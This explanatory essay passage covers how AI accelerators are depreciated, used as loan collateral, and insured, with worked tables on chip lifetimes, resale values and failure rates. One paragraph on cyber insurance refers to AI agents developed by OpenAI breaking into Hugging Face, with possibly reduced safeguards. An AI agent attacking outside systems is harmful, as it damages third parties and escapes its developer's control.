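A company that buys accelerators must estimate how long they will be useful. Accountants spread the purchase price over that period, a practice called depreciation. A longer period makes each year's profit look higher. The table shows this for $10 billion of accelerators that will be worth nothing at the end of the period.

| Assumed life | Cost charged each year | Value in the accounts after three years |
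|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.3 billion | $0 |
| 5 years | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 6 years | $1.7 billion | $5.0 billion |

Large companies have reached different conclusions about how long servers last. From January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster. In the same month, Meta raised its figure for most servers from five years to five and a half. Both figures cover many kinds of server, so neither is a direct estimate for accelerators.

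Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two to three years and that large technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming longer lives. Nvidia told analysts that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years and that chips from 2020 were still in heavy use. Both had a financial interest in how long chips are thought to last, because Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares and Nvidia wants customers to believe that its chips keep their value.

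They were also partly talking about different things. A chip can work perfectly after six years and still be a poor use of electricity if a new one does ten times as much work with the same power. Failure data can show how many chips will survive, but not what customers will pay to use them.

The survival rate still matters. If 2% of accelerators fail permanently each year, 89% are left after six years, compared with only 61% if 8% fail each year. The published failure rates described earlier don't show which rate is closer to the truth, because most count errors or interruptions, which can happen without a chip failing permanently. Many of the studies also ended long before the chips were six years old.

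Compute providers hold much better evidence. They know when they retired each chip, whether it had broken, and how its rental price fell as it aged. A table of these figures by chip model would let investors check the depreciation period. Competitors and customers could also use it to estimate how low a provider might go on price.

### Loans secured on chips

Depreciation matters even more to lenders that accept accelerators as collateral, which they can take and sell if a borrower doesn't repay. In August 2023, CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, borrowed $2.3 billion this way from lenders led by Magnetar and Blackstone.

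A lender can ask for purchase invoices and serial numbers, inspect the data centre, and read the contracts with the customers who rent the chips. Those contracts may be worth more to the lender than the hardware. If a financially strong customer has promised to pay for five years, the lender can expect repayment even if the resale price of the chips collapses.

The value of the chips themselves is harder to find out. Suppose a provider borrows $7 billion against $10 billion of accelerators and repays it in equal parts over five years. After two years, the provider owes $4.2 billion.

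| Yearly fall in resale value | Value after two years | Left over after repaying the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $6.4 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 30% | $4.9 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 40% | $3.6 billion | Shortfall of $0.6 billion |

The lender needs to estimate how much the chips' resale value falls each year but has little history to base this on. Past sales of a few thousand chips are a poor guide to the price a bankrupt provider would get if it had to sell 200,000 at once.

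Fault histories would also help, because an inspection can miss silent data corruption. A lender could require the provider to keep each chip's test results and repair records and to hand them over with the hardware after a default. Buyers would probably pay more for a used chip with these records, as they do for a used car with a service history.

The bullwhip effect adds a risk that lenders can't see in chip-level data. If AI developers reduce their orders together, providers lose income just as many used accelerators go on sale. Providers that borrowed against their accelerators would then be most likely to default when that collateral is worth least. A lender that examines one provider at a time could approve ten loans that each seem sensible but all depend on the same two or three developers.

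### What insurers can see

Insurers set prices by estimating how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost. They have long experience of fires and power failures in ordinary data centres, but much less experience of halls of liquid-cooled accelerators, where one leak could damage equipment worth many times more.

When records are few, a perfect safety history is weak evidence of safety. If an event has not happened in n years of observation, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n a year, at 95% confidence. If 20 sites go one year without a serious leak, the true rate could be as high as about 15% per site per year. With 300 sites, the upper limit falls to 1%. Several providers could combine their records to show that their buildings are safe, even if none has enough sites to do so alone.

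Ordinary property insurance covers few of the losses that occur in AI computing. It generally pays for sudden physical damage and excludes wear and defects. It would normally cover damage from a burst cooling pipe, but probably not a GPU whose circuits slowly degrade until it returns wrong answers, even if those errors ruined a week of training.

Business interruption insurance, which covers lost income, often depends on the same kind of damage and starts only after a waiting period. The 10-minute restarts of a very large training run may each be far too short for a claim, however much time they waste in total. The developer would also have to prove what a delayed model would have earned.

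Cyber insurance is a better fit for a victim of a break-in, such as Hugging Face. It is less clear how it would apply to OpenAI, which developed the attacking agents. OpenAI's insurer might ask whether the company had deliberately reduced its safeguards and whether staff had seen earlier warnings. Public reports do not establish what insurance either company had or whether anyone made a claim.

Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims connected with any use of AI. Insurers rely on most customers not having a claim at the same time, so they worry especially that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers on the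 same day.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered policies that pay if a model performs worse than its supplier promised. To write one, the insurer needs test results and an agreed measure of performance, so the supplier must disclose information it might not give its own customers. Such cover works best for a narrow task with a clear right answer, such as detecting fraud. Garbled answers from a general chatbot are much harder to insure against, because even the developer's own tests can miss them, as Anthropic's did in 2025.

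Insurers could help gather failure data by offering lower premiums in return for it. A cloud provider that wouldn't show its repair records to a competitor might show them to an insurer under a confidentiality agreement, and the insurer could combine them with other providers' records. But the companies with the worst records would have the least reason to take part, and the largest could bear their own losses instead of buying insurance. A developer might also hesitate to record a near miss if it expected its insurer to see the record before renewing its policy.
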